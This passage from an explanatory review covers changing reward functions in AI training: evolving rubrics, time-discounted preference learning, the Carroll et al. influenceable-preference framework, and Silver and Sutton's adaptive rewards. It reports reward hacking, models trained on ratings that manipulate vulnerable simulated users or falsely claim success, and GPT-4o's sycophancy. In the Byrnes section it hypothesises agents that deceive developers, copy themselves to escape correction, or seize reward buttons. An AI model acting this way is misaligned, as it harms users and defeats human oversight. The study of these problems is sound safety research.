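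$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \text{Judge}(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes initial criteria based on what it finds. These criteria stay in use throughout training. At every training step, the policy writes several reports, and the rubric writer reads them alongside the existing criteria. It proposes positive criteria for strengths or new facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria for bad habits. Shao and colleagues give the example of a policy that copies passages word for word from its sources to make its citations look precise.

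Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for describing a drug's main trial and 1 for describing its side effects. A report that fully describes the trial but only half covers the side effects scores 2.5/3, or 0.83, even if it consists of copied passages. Adding a criterion with a weight of −1 for copying lowers that report's score to 0.5 and leaves an original report with the same coverage at 0.83.

To stop the list from growing at every step, the system discards any added criterion that gives all the current reports the same score, and of the rest it keeps only those whose scores vary most. This is reasonable because the training method learns from differences between reports on the same question, so a criterion that all of them meet has no effect. However, the rule also discards criteria that every report fails, including any that describe something important the policy can't yet do. And once a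 criterion against copying has worked, the system may drop it, so the policy could start copying again without penalty until the rubric writer detects it.

Shao and colleagues first compared rubrics that stayed fixed, over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. They scored the results on four benchmarks, one of which, SQAv2, consists of questions about scientific literature:

| Fixed rubric | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
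|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Written for each question without a search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written for each question after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Training with the general rubric improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on the other three. The rubric may not be the only cause of the declines, because all the training questions in these runs were about science.

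They then compared the best of these fixed rubrics with rubrics that changed during training. Keeping the rubrics fixed lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on, as one would expect if a fixed rubric becomes less useful over time. The effect is modest compared with that of the full run of reinforcement learning, which raised the average by 11.7 points, from 53.9 to 65.6, although on a slightly different set of benchmarks. Most of the benefit seems to come from starting with good criteria for each question.

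The rubric writer and the judge don't have to be much more capable than the policy. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the policy from, for both roles, 1,000 steps of training still added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT-4.1 models they normally used. A higher reward during training did not always mean better benchmark results, so the reward was still only a proxy.

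### Evidence from 2026

Two full training runs can diverge for many reasons, so the difference between them is weak evidence about any one update. *RARE* (2026) isolates a single revision by splitting training into two branches at the first accepted rubric revision for each type of video. Both branches start from the same checkpoint and see the same data in the same order, but one keeps the old rubric and the other uses the new one. The updated branch was ahead by an average of 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. Twenty steps is a short run, but the design makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything other than the rubric. *RARE* also finds that as the policy changes, more of the initial criteria reach the point where all eight answers in a group get full credit.

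A criterion can also have little effect because of how the system uses it. *EvoRS*, which revises the entire reward system, gives the example of an answer with made-up statistics. Adding a criterion about evidence may barely lower the answer's score. If the reward is the average of ten criteria and the answer fails only the new one, it still gets 0.9. A deduction for unsupported claims would be more effective. Starting from a simple fixed reward and reviewing it every five steps, *EvoRS* improved on the original policy by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in roleplay. Reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high score without doing what the designers intended, increased under the earlier methods in the comparison, including those that update their criteria. So updating only the criteria does not always prevent overoptimisation. The final scores also come from language models, which may share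 some of the training judge's blind spots.

Most of these updates also come too late to prevent a problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that they respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced, and it looks for ways to exploit a rubric before reinforcement learning starts. *EvoRubrics* (2026) shortens the delay by training the rubric writer alongside the policy within each step.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns, without measuring the effect, that linking a policy and its evaluator more closely can lead both to settle on the same shortcuts if they adapt to each other with no outside check. *DR Tulu* reduces this risk by basing its initial criteria on documents from a search. But if an evaluator did adopt the policy's shortcuts, its scores would show steady progress, so developers would need a separate standard to detect the problem.

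A changing rubric makes progress harder to measure even when nothing goes wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that a later checkpoint may score better only because the standard has changed. It suggests keeping core criteria such as factuality and safety fixed and changing only the detailed ones. The survey also cites a proof that for any finite set of fixed criteria, there is some true reward uncorrelated with them. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish whether a particular rubric is close to that case.

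### When the comparisons themselves go out of date

Keeping old comparisons has been safe so far because the gold model's standard never changed. A comparison between two clumsy answers from the first round is still correct in the fourth. But if people's preferences change, old comparisons can become wrong, and a reward model trained on both old and new ones will learn a mixture of past and present preferences.

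Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, deal with this by giving older comparisons less weight. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each comparison has a date $t_i$, and the present is $T$. Let $m_i$ be the margin by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one under the present reward, which the method expresses through the policy's own probabilities. Training then minimises

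$$\sum_i \gamma^{(T-1)-t_i}\, \log\left(1 + e^{-m_i}\right)$$

The logarithm is large if the reward ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and close to zero if it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. With $\gamma = 1$, every comparison counts equally, as in ordinary DPO. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison from 50 steps before the latest counts for about 8% as much as the latest one.

In one experiment, researchers spread comparisons over 100 time steps and labelled them with one reward model before a change point and another after it. If the change comes at step 81, only 20% of the data reflects present preferences. Ordinary DPO treats that 20% as noise and learns the old preferences. The weighted method with $\gamma = 0.95$ gives the last 20 steps about 65% of the total weight, so it learns the new preferences even if every label has reversed. Its accuracy stayed above 50% in all these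 tests, and it beat the ordinary methods by up to 20% where the change was recent and affected most comparisons.

Another experiment used survey answers from different countries and moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The weighted method predicted the final opinions with over 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored dates. Adding the time step to each prompt made no meaningful difference. The test step never appeared in training, so the model would have had to work out the direction of change and extend it.

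Discounting older data loses information if preferences haven't changed. At $\gamma = 0.95$, 100 steps of data carry only about as much information as 38 equally weighted ones. Son and colleagues found that their method still matched ordinary DPO on data without drift, presumably because there was plenty of it. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker than the usual one. The error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons instead of the square root, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. The theory also assumes that the designer knows the variation budget, which is the total amount by which preferences can have changed, because the best $\gamma$ depends on it.

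All the drift in these experiments is simulated. Swapping one reward model for another produces a clean change at a known date, and interpolating between two countries is at best a rough imitation of how opinion moves within one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that alignment research relies too much on single snapshots of what people prefer, and that repeated observations over time can reveal whether and how preferences change. The distinction between change and noise matters for any weighting scheme. If someone judges the same pair of answers differently in March and in June, they may have changed their mind, in which case the March judgment should count for less. Or they may be inconsistent, in which case both judgments are equally good evidence and the best estimate is their average. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they ask each person only once.

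## A user whose preferences change

Son and colleagues give recent judgements more weight because people may have changed their minds since making the older ones. Their method treats these changes as coming from outside the system, like a change of fashion. But a system that talks to somebody every day may itself affect what that person wants. If its reward follows the person's preferences, it can then score well either by doing what the person wants or by making the person easier to please.

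*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user with health problems who tells an AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, the user asks it to order fast food, and it is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise the user's future satisfaction, and soothing the user's worries produces more satisfaction than encouraging healthy meals. The assistant will then soothe the user, who will end up eating badly and feeling content about it. The user would approve of this outcome by then, even though it would have horrified them at the start.

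### A reward function for each state of mind

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP):

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, as before. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a cognitive state of the person, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge the agent's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the person's next cognitive state. Because this probability depends on the action $a_t$, the agent can affect which reward function the person has next.

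Each $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. This is realistic because people have views about how others should treat them in other states. For example, a sober person may want a friend to take away their car keys if they get drunk, even if they object at the time.

In practice, a person's reward function here means whatever the best available learning method would infer from that person at that moment. Hunger, mood and false beliefs are therefore included unless the method can separate them from preferences. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, food loses value after a meal, although the formula for reward stays the same. A method that didn't track hunger would record this as a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count such cases as changes in reward, but they leave the question open because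 the factors are so hard to separate.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to all the reward functions that the person could come to have. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step up to the horizon $H$, the number of steps that count. The process is then ambiguous if no policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$ As with proxy loss, disagreements matter only if they change which policy is best.

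### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he returns to his usual self. His two reward functions are:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | 10 | −100 |
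| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, Bob's usual self would give a total reward of 100 to a system that always does nothing and −1,000 to one that always shows conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give the first −1,000 and the second 1,000. The two reward functions have different best policies, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

A designer might try to avoid taking sides by scoring each step according to Bob's preferences at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

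$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Bob starts with his usual preferences, so the first conspiracy theory gets a reward of −100. His preferences have changed by the second step, and each later conspiracy theory gets +100.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
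| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

The system does best by converting Bob if the horizon is longer than two steps. After that it does exactly what he wants, so the proxy loss is zero from the second step onwards if the intended objective is defined by his preferences at each step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning optimize something close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

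The real-time reward can even favour an action that every version of the person objects to. In another example, a person's original self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced self rates them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. But over ten steps inaction earns only 50, while influencing the person until the last step earns 185, because the influenced self rates both actions higher. A company that rewards a chatbot for user ratings could have this problem if people rate more generously in some moods.

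Carroll and colleagues argue that even if Bob's numbers are right, a defender of the real-time reward can conclude that converting him is best only by assuming that a person's rewards can be added up over time and compared between different versions of that person. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Letting Bob's usual self state an objection large enough to outweigh all the later rewards wouldn't help, because his other self could raise its own numbers in response, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

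Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired but wants them once she is energised. Her rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A rule based only on rewards and transitions must treat both cases alike. The model could include whatever distinguishes the cases, but someone would have to identify that difference in every new situation, which is hard in an open-ended environment.

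### Keeping to the first preferences

The obvious alternative is to learn the person's preferences once, at the start, and score everything by those:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This initial reward is a fixed reward function. If Bob starts as his usual self, the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he then happens to stop believing them, it tries to convert him back, because his initial preferences still determine its reward. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot might likewise keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed in the first session, even though the user would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the reward model at intervals doesn't necessarily help,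 since a locked-in Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

A system scored by a user's initial preferences can still have reason to act in ways that change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. The initial reward favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, because that is what he wanted at the start. The push changes his preferences as a side effect, and from then on he would score each step at −10. In examples like this, the person's later dissatisfaction can be arbitrarily large without affecting the initial reward.

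### Short and long horizons

The table for Bob suggests keeping the horizon short. Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 supports part of this idea by showing what happens when the horizon is long. It covers finite processes without randomness in which the person has two possible cognitive states. The person starts in $\theta_N$, and a certain action in some reachable state moves them permanently to $\theta_I$. Let $\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step if policy $\pi$ runs forever from state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, $s_I$ the state just after the influence, and $\Pi_N$ the set of policies that never influence the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\epsilon > 0$,

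$$\bar{r}(\pi, s_I, \theta_I) - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_N} \bar{r}(\pi', s_0, \theta_N) > \epsilon$$

If a person yields even slightly more reward per step once influenced, then every policy that maximises the real-time reward over a long enough horizon will influence them.

This is because the system loses reward once when it influences the user but gains reward at every later step. Suppose Bob's conversion were permanent and still gave a reward of −100 on the first step, but earned only 11 per step afterwards, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. Converting him would earn more total reward than leaving him alone over any horizon longer than 111 steps.

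A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the incentive for influence that is rewarded only later. But a system that looks only one step ahead will still choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click and leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A longer horizon would account for that harm, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, but a system that looks further ahead could also learn that making users addicted increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where influence is impossible at a horizon of one step and, at longer horizons, increases the system's total reward only from six to fifteen steps.

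It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube chose each video for its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in the whole session. That effect depends on what the system recommends next, so picking the video with the highest prediction is less short-sighted than it looks. If developers keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version, this is equivalent to a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. It would converge on that policy if predictions were accurate and users stayed the same, but real predictions are noisy and users change.

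### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This includes side effects, such as Derek's loss of his ambition.

The table assumes that Bob starts as his usual self and that the horizon is longer than two steps.

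| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Favours whichever preferences give higher scores |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Locks in old preferences |
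| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Can't help people improve on the course they would have taken anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but the system may not alter their natural course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
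| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May permit only inaction |

Ordinary RLHF resembles the final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. One can also see RLHF as a myopic reward, since each answer is a single step. These comparisons are loose, because existing methods were not designed for changing preferences.

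ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. Let $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ be the policy of doing nothing, and let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ again be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ as judged in cognitive state $\theta$. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Among the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD selects one for which no other qualifying policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This still allows the system to influence the person in some cases. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would see staying stuck as the worst outcome whether still undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the system may encourage either career.

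Inaction always meets the condition because it is as good as itself. Any other policy is ruled out if even one person the user might become objects to it. Bob's usual self therefore vetoes the conspiracy theories, but the tired Diana also vetoes the nudge. The more ways a system can change its user, the more possible selves can object, so a capable system in an open-ended environment might be allowed to do very little. The robot that planned for the worst candidate reward had a similar problem with unfamiliar terrain.

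It is also unclear what doing nothing means for many systems. A recommender, for example, has to show its users something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inactive option, but acknowledge this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Updating the reward

If a reward function is fixed to a user's initial preferences, it doesn't account for the user sensibly changing their mind. Developers can keep updating it to match the user's latest preferences, but it will then reflect every change, including those the system caused, and so can reward the system for causing them.

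More frequent updates don't solve this. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular reviews worked because people's values never changed, so the designer applied the same standard each time. If designers reviewed Bob's system by asking him about it every week, they might hear one complaint and then only praise.

An update therefore needs some evidence from outside the system's influence. Developers could rely on what users said before they started using the system, or on the views of similar people who have never used it. The first option risks locking users into their old preferences. The second is close to the natural-shifts reward. It would penalize a good tutor as well as a manipulative one, because a student who comes to love mathematics through tutoring has also changed in a way they would not have alone.

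### Language models trained on users' ratings

Some of these incentives appear in experiments with language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected rated conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on them. There were four kinds of conversation:

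| Conversation | What the user rates well | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The conversation after a choice that felt good | To play down the dangers |
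| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely shown it. The larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Williams and colleagues first simulated users who all rewarded bad behaviour, then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% did. Descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful desires in these users and give everyone else appropriate advice, because it could earn the most reward from both groups that way. This makes the problem hard to detect with averages. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

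The two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The other used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

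These results are good evidence that training on ratings can reward a model for influencing the person who gives them, but weaker evidence that a model will learn to change what people want. All the users were simulated, and most of the learned behaviour exploited wishes and blind spots they already had. The advice conversations come closest to Bob's case, because the model steered an undecided user into an action that improved the user's later ratings, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. The conversations also had only one or two steps, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to produce clearly more harm. Slow changes in preference, which take many steps to develop, therefore remain mostly untested.

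### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with real users when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on 25 April. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day.

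The training combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

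OpenAI had a sensible reason to update the reward with the new signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But part of the check on the update relied on the same kind of evidence. Before launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and measured, among other things, how they rated it and how much they used it. The results were good, as one would expect of a model trained to earn good ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks and decided to trust the users' response. Facebook had made a similar mistake when it judged changes to its ranking partly by their effect on the metric that needed correcting.

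OpenAI is cautious about causes in its account. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the update also altered how the model handled memory and newer data. The company published no experiment that separates these effects. The episode was too short to show whether the model changed anyone's preferences, but it does show that a company can add a signal from users and end up with a model whose behavior is further from what the company wants for them.

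OpenAI says people's use of ChatGPT had also changed, with far more of them asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. An agreeable answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking their medicine than to someone who wants a birthday poem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the ratings look good.

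### Which self has authority

If no formula can choose between the versions of a person, an old alternative is to give authority to a better-informed self. Philosophers have described an ideal observer who knows all the facts, is impartial and judges calmly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed relying on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In terms of the eight objectives, this is a privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody is ever in such a state, so we can't collect the judgements a person would make in it. Derek's case also shows that maximising even the right preferences can push the person away from them.

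Carroll and colleagues draw on Parfit to conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends and relatives in acceptable ways without a theory of which self's preferences should count.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that no version of a person's preferences should be the target of alignment. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once their preferences change. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. If the user who had sworn off fast food asked for it,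 such an assistant might mention the earlier request and then place the order.

A public standard has a clear advantage over a reward based on satisfaction, because a system can't meet it merely by changing one user's mind. But whoever writes the standard has to decide when a reminder becomes nagging and when encouragement becomes manipulation, which is most of the original problem. A system with millions of users might also influence the public debate that sets the standard.

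Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply directly to Carroll and colleagues in *Constructive Alignment*, objecting that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not inherently bad. They cite a randomised experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarised and reported greater well-being. People's views and feelings already depend on the systems around them, so preferences that develop without such influence may be hard to find.

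They propose to let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change the person. One limit concerns inner coherence. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to values. If $D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t)$ measures how far the layers disagree at time $t$ about what to do, the system must keep the total over the whole interaction within a tolerance:

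$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

In the fast-food case, this would count against an assistant that kept satisfying a craving that conflicted with the user's longer-term goals. Another limit, reflective endorsement, restricts how much the person, judging by their final preferences, may regret what happened.

The proposal is a sketch with no experiments, and neither of these limits clearly protects Bob. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he will approve of his conversion in retrospect, just as under the final reward, and if the conversion is thorough, his layers will be consistent with one another. Kanwal and Tran also want influence to be well grounded in evidence and bounded against manipulation. Bob's protection would have to come mostly from those requirements, and somebody must decide which ways of changing his mind are legitimate in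 order to apply them.

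## Silver and Sutton's proposal for rewards that adapt

Silver and Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, want users' feedback to keep revising the reward, even though a reward that follows a user's preferences can create an incentive for a system to change those preferences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they predict that the next generation of agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years, and much less from human writing.

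Silver and Sutton argue that rewards currently depend too much on "prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an answer looks good before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but only someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was tasty. Other grounded signals, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material, don't depend on anyone's opinion.

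Silver and Sutton present adaptation partly as a safety benefit. A fixed system may no longer suit its surroundings when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live. An agent that keeps learning could adjust, and it could notice that it was upsetting people and stop.

No single signal would suit a general-purpose assistant, because users want different things. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that is a neural network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. That number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user wants to get fitter, or be an exam result if the user wants to learn Spanish.

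### Two levels of optimisation

The proposal has two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximises a combination of measured signals. At the upper level, the combination itself changes so as to improve the user's feedback. Silver and Sutton describe this only in words, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let $x_t$ be the list of signals at time $t$, $w$ their weights, and $F$ the user's reported satisfaction:

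$$\pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t w^\top x_t\Big], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_{w} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[F]$$

Suppose a fitness assistant can choose between two daily plans, and its reward gives 1 point for every thousand steps. The weight on sleep can change:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Reward at 1 point per hour of sleep | Reward at 3 points per hour | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
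| Long walks late in the evening | 14,000 | 6 hours | 20 | 32 | 3 |
| Shorter walks and early nights | 9,000 | 8 hours | 17 | 33 | 8 |

With the lower weight, the assistant recommends the long walks and leaves the user exhausted. The poor ratings lead the upper level to try other weights. Once an hour of sleep is worth more than 2.5 points, the assistant switches plans. The user never has to write a rule about sleep. The assistant can learn from thousands of measurements between ratings, so it needs little human feedback.

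The delivery robot could benefit in the same way. After the thieves arrived, residents' complaints would shift the reward from parcels dropped off to parcels received. Complaints could also correct the reward when residents began to dislike night deliveries.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton add that one can treat the human feedback as the overall objective, and the reward function as something the system constructs to maximise it. Singh and colleagues' search for evolved rewards had this structure, with fitness in place of feedback. But they could test each candidate reward over many simulated lives, whereas an assistant has one user, who would experience the effects of every bad candidate.

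Silver and Sutton leave most of the upper level unspecified. They don't say how often the reward should change, how to identify which signal led to a poor rating, or whose feedback counts when people disagree. They also don't explain what would keep the agent from raising the ratings without improving the user's fitness. They call the idea a sketch of one possible approach and say that trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward but doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

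Silver and Sutton give the example of an agent that makes paperclips. People's concern would lead to a change in its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. This works only if the agent allows the update and people become concerned early enough, just as periodic updates in the recommender model work only if the agent changes the world slowly.

### How an agent could exploit the feedback

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, thinks a sufficiently capable agent would defeat the plan. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) discusses future agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Today's language models worry him less in this respect because they learn most of their behaviour from human text.

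He starts with how an agent could exploit the measured signals. An agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for sleep could drug the user. An agent with a long-term goal of good Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam. Adding human feedback creates another signal to exploit, since the agent could force people to rate it well, or change them so that they show less distress.

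Byrnes then considers the upper level, though he says he may have misread it. He pictures a small learning system that sets the weights on perhaps 100 signals, guided by a "good" button and a "bad" button. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting of the weights leads a capable agent to do something dangerous, a better method of choosing among them doesn't help.

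With the fitness assistant, for example, suppose the paint shaker registers 40,000 steps while the user sleeps for 8 hours. At 3 points per hour of sleep, this scores 64, compared with 33 for the plan the user liked. If steps have any positive weight, the shaker scores higher than any plan with fewer, real steps and the same amount of sleep. Setting that weight to zero removes the incentive to use the shaker, but the reward then depends only on sleep, so sedating the user scores best. The developers could add heart rate to check that the steps are real, but the agent would then look for the easiest remaining way to exploit the reward.

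Byrnes argues from examples, which doesn't prove that every reward in Silver and Sutton's scheme is dangerous. The neural network they propose could represent far more than a weighted sum of 100 signals, and could perhaps learn to recognise a paint shaker. But it would still depend on what sensors record and what users report, and a capable agent can influence both. In Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, weaker systems have already exploited users' ratings without coercing anyone.

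### Why repairs may stop working

Developers already deal with bad rewards through what Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". They train the agent, see what it does, and if they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. The repairs to coding tests followed this pattern. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working for some time and to produce impressive, profitable systems.

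He argues that the loop stops working once an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as another obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to change its reward could hide what it is doing or copy itself to a computer they don't control. The loop can also keep developers from noticing that this point is near. If an early agent tries and fails to deceive them, they will correct the visible deception and may conclude that they have solved the problem.

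A later update also can't correct some single actions. Byrnes points out that if an agent copies itself elsewhere or edits its own reward function, correction may be impossible by the time anyone gives it a lower reward. By contrast, a fitness assistant that recommends a bad walk can do better the next day.

Byrnes sees problems with several possible remedies. Preventing the agent from acting on its motives would pit people against an increasingly capable opponent. Rewarding only the next hour's results would reduce the incentive for long-term scheming, but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He thinks a good reward function probably exists, but that nobody has yet designed one that gives strong reason to expect a safe agent.

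### Objections and replies

One commenter argued that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build such capable agents. If AI researchers earned rewards for papers that merely looked convincing or code that only passed tests, their real abilities would stop improving. Byrnes replied that a person could hold a reward button and press it only after checking the final result. Somebody who asked an agent to earn a billion dollars could wait to press it until the money was in the bank and they had done due diligence. They wouldn't need to understand every step, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

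He thought this would be enough to build a profitable agent, until the agent became able to seize the button. But he didn't think it would produce reliable alignment research, because people can find a wrong argument convincing. The commenter was more optimistic, arguing that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding it. They seem to disagree mainly about how well people can check an agent's work, which probably varies by task, since a bank balance is much easier to check than the long-term effects of a new reward function.

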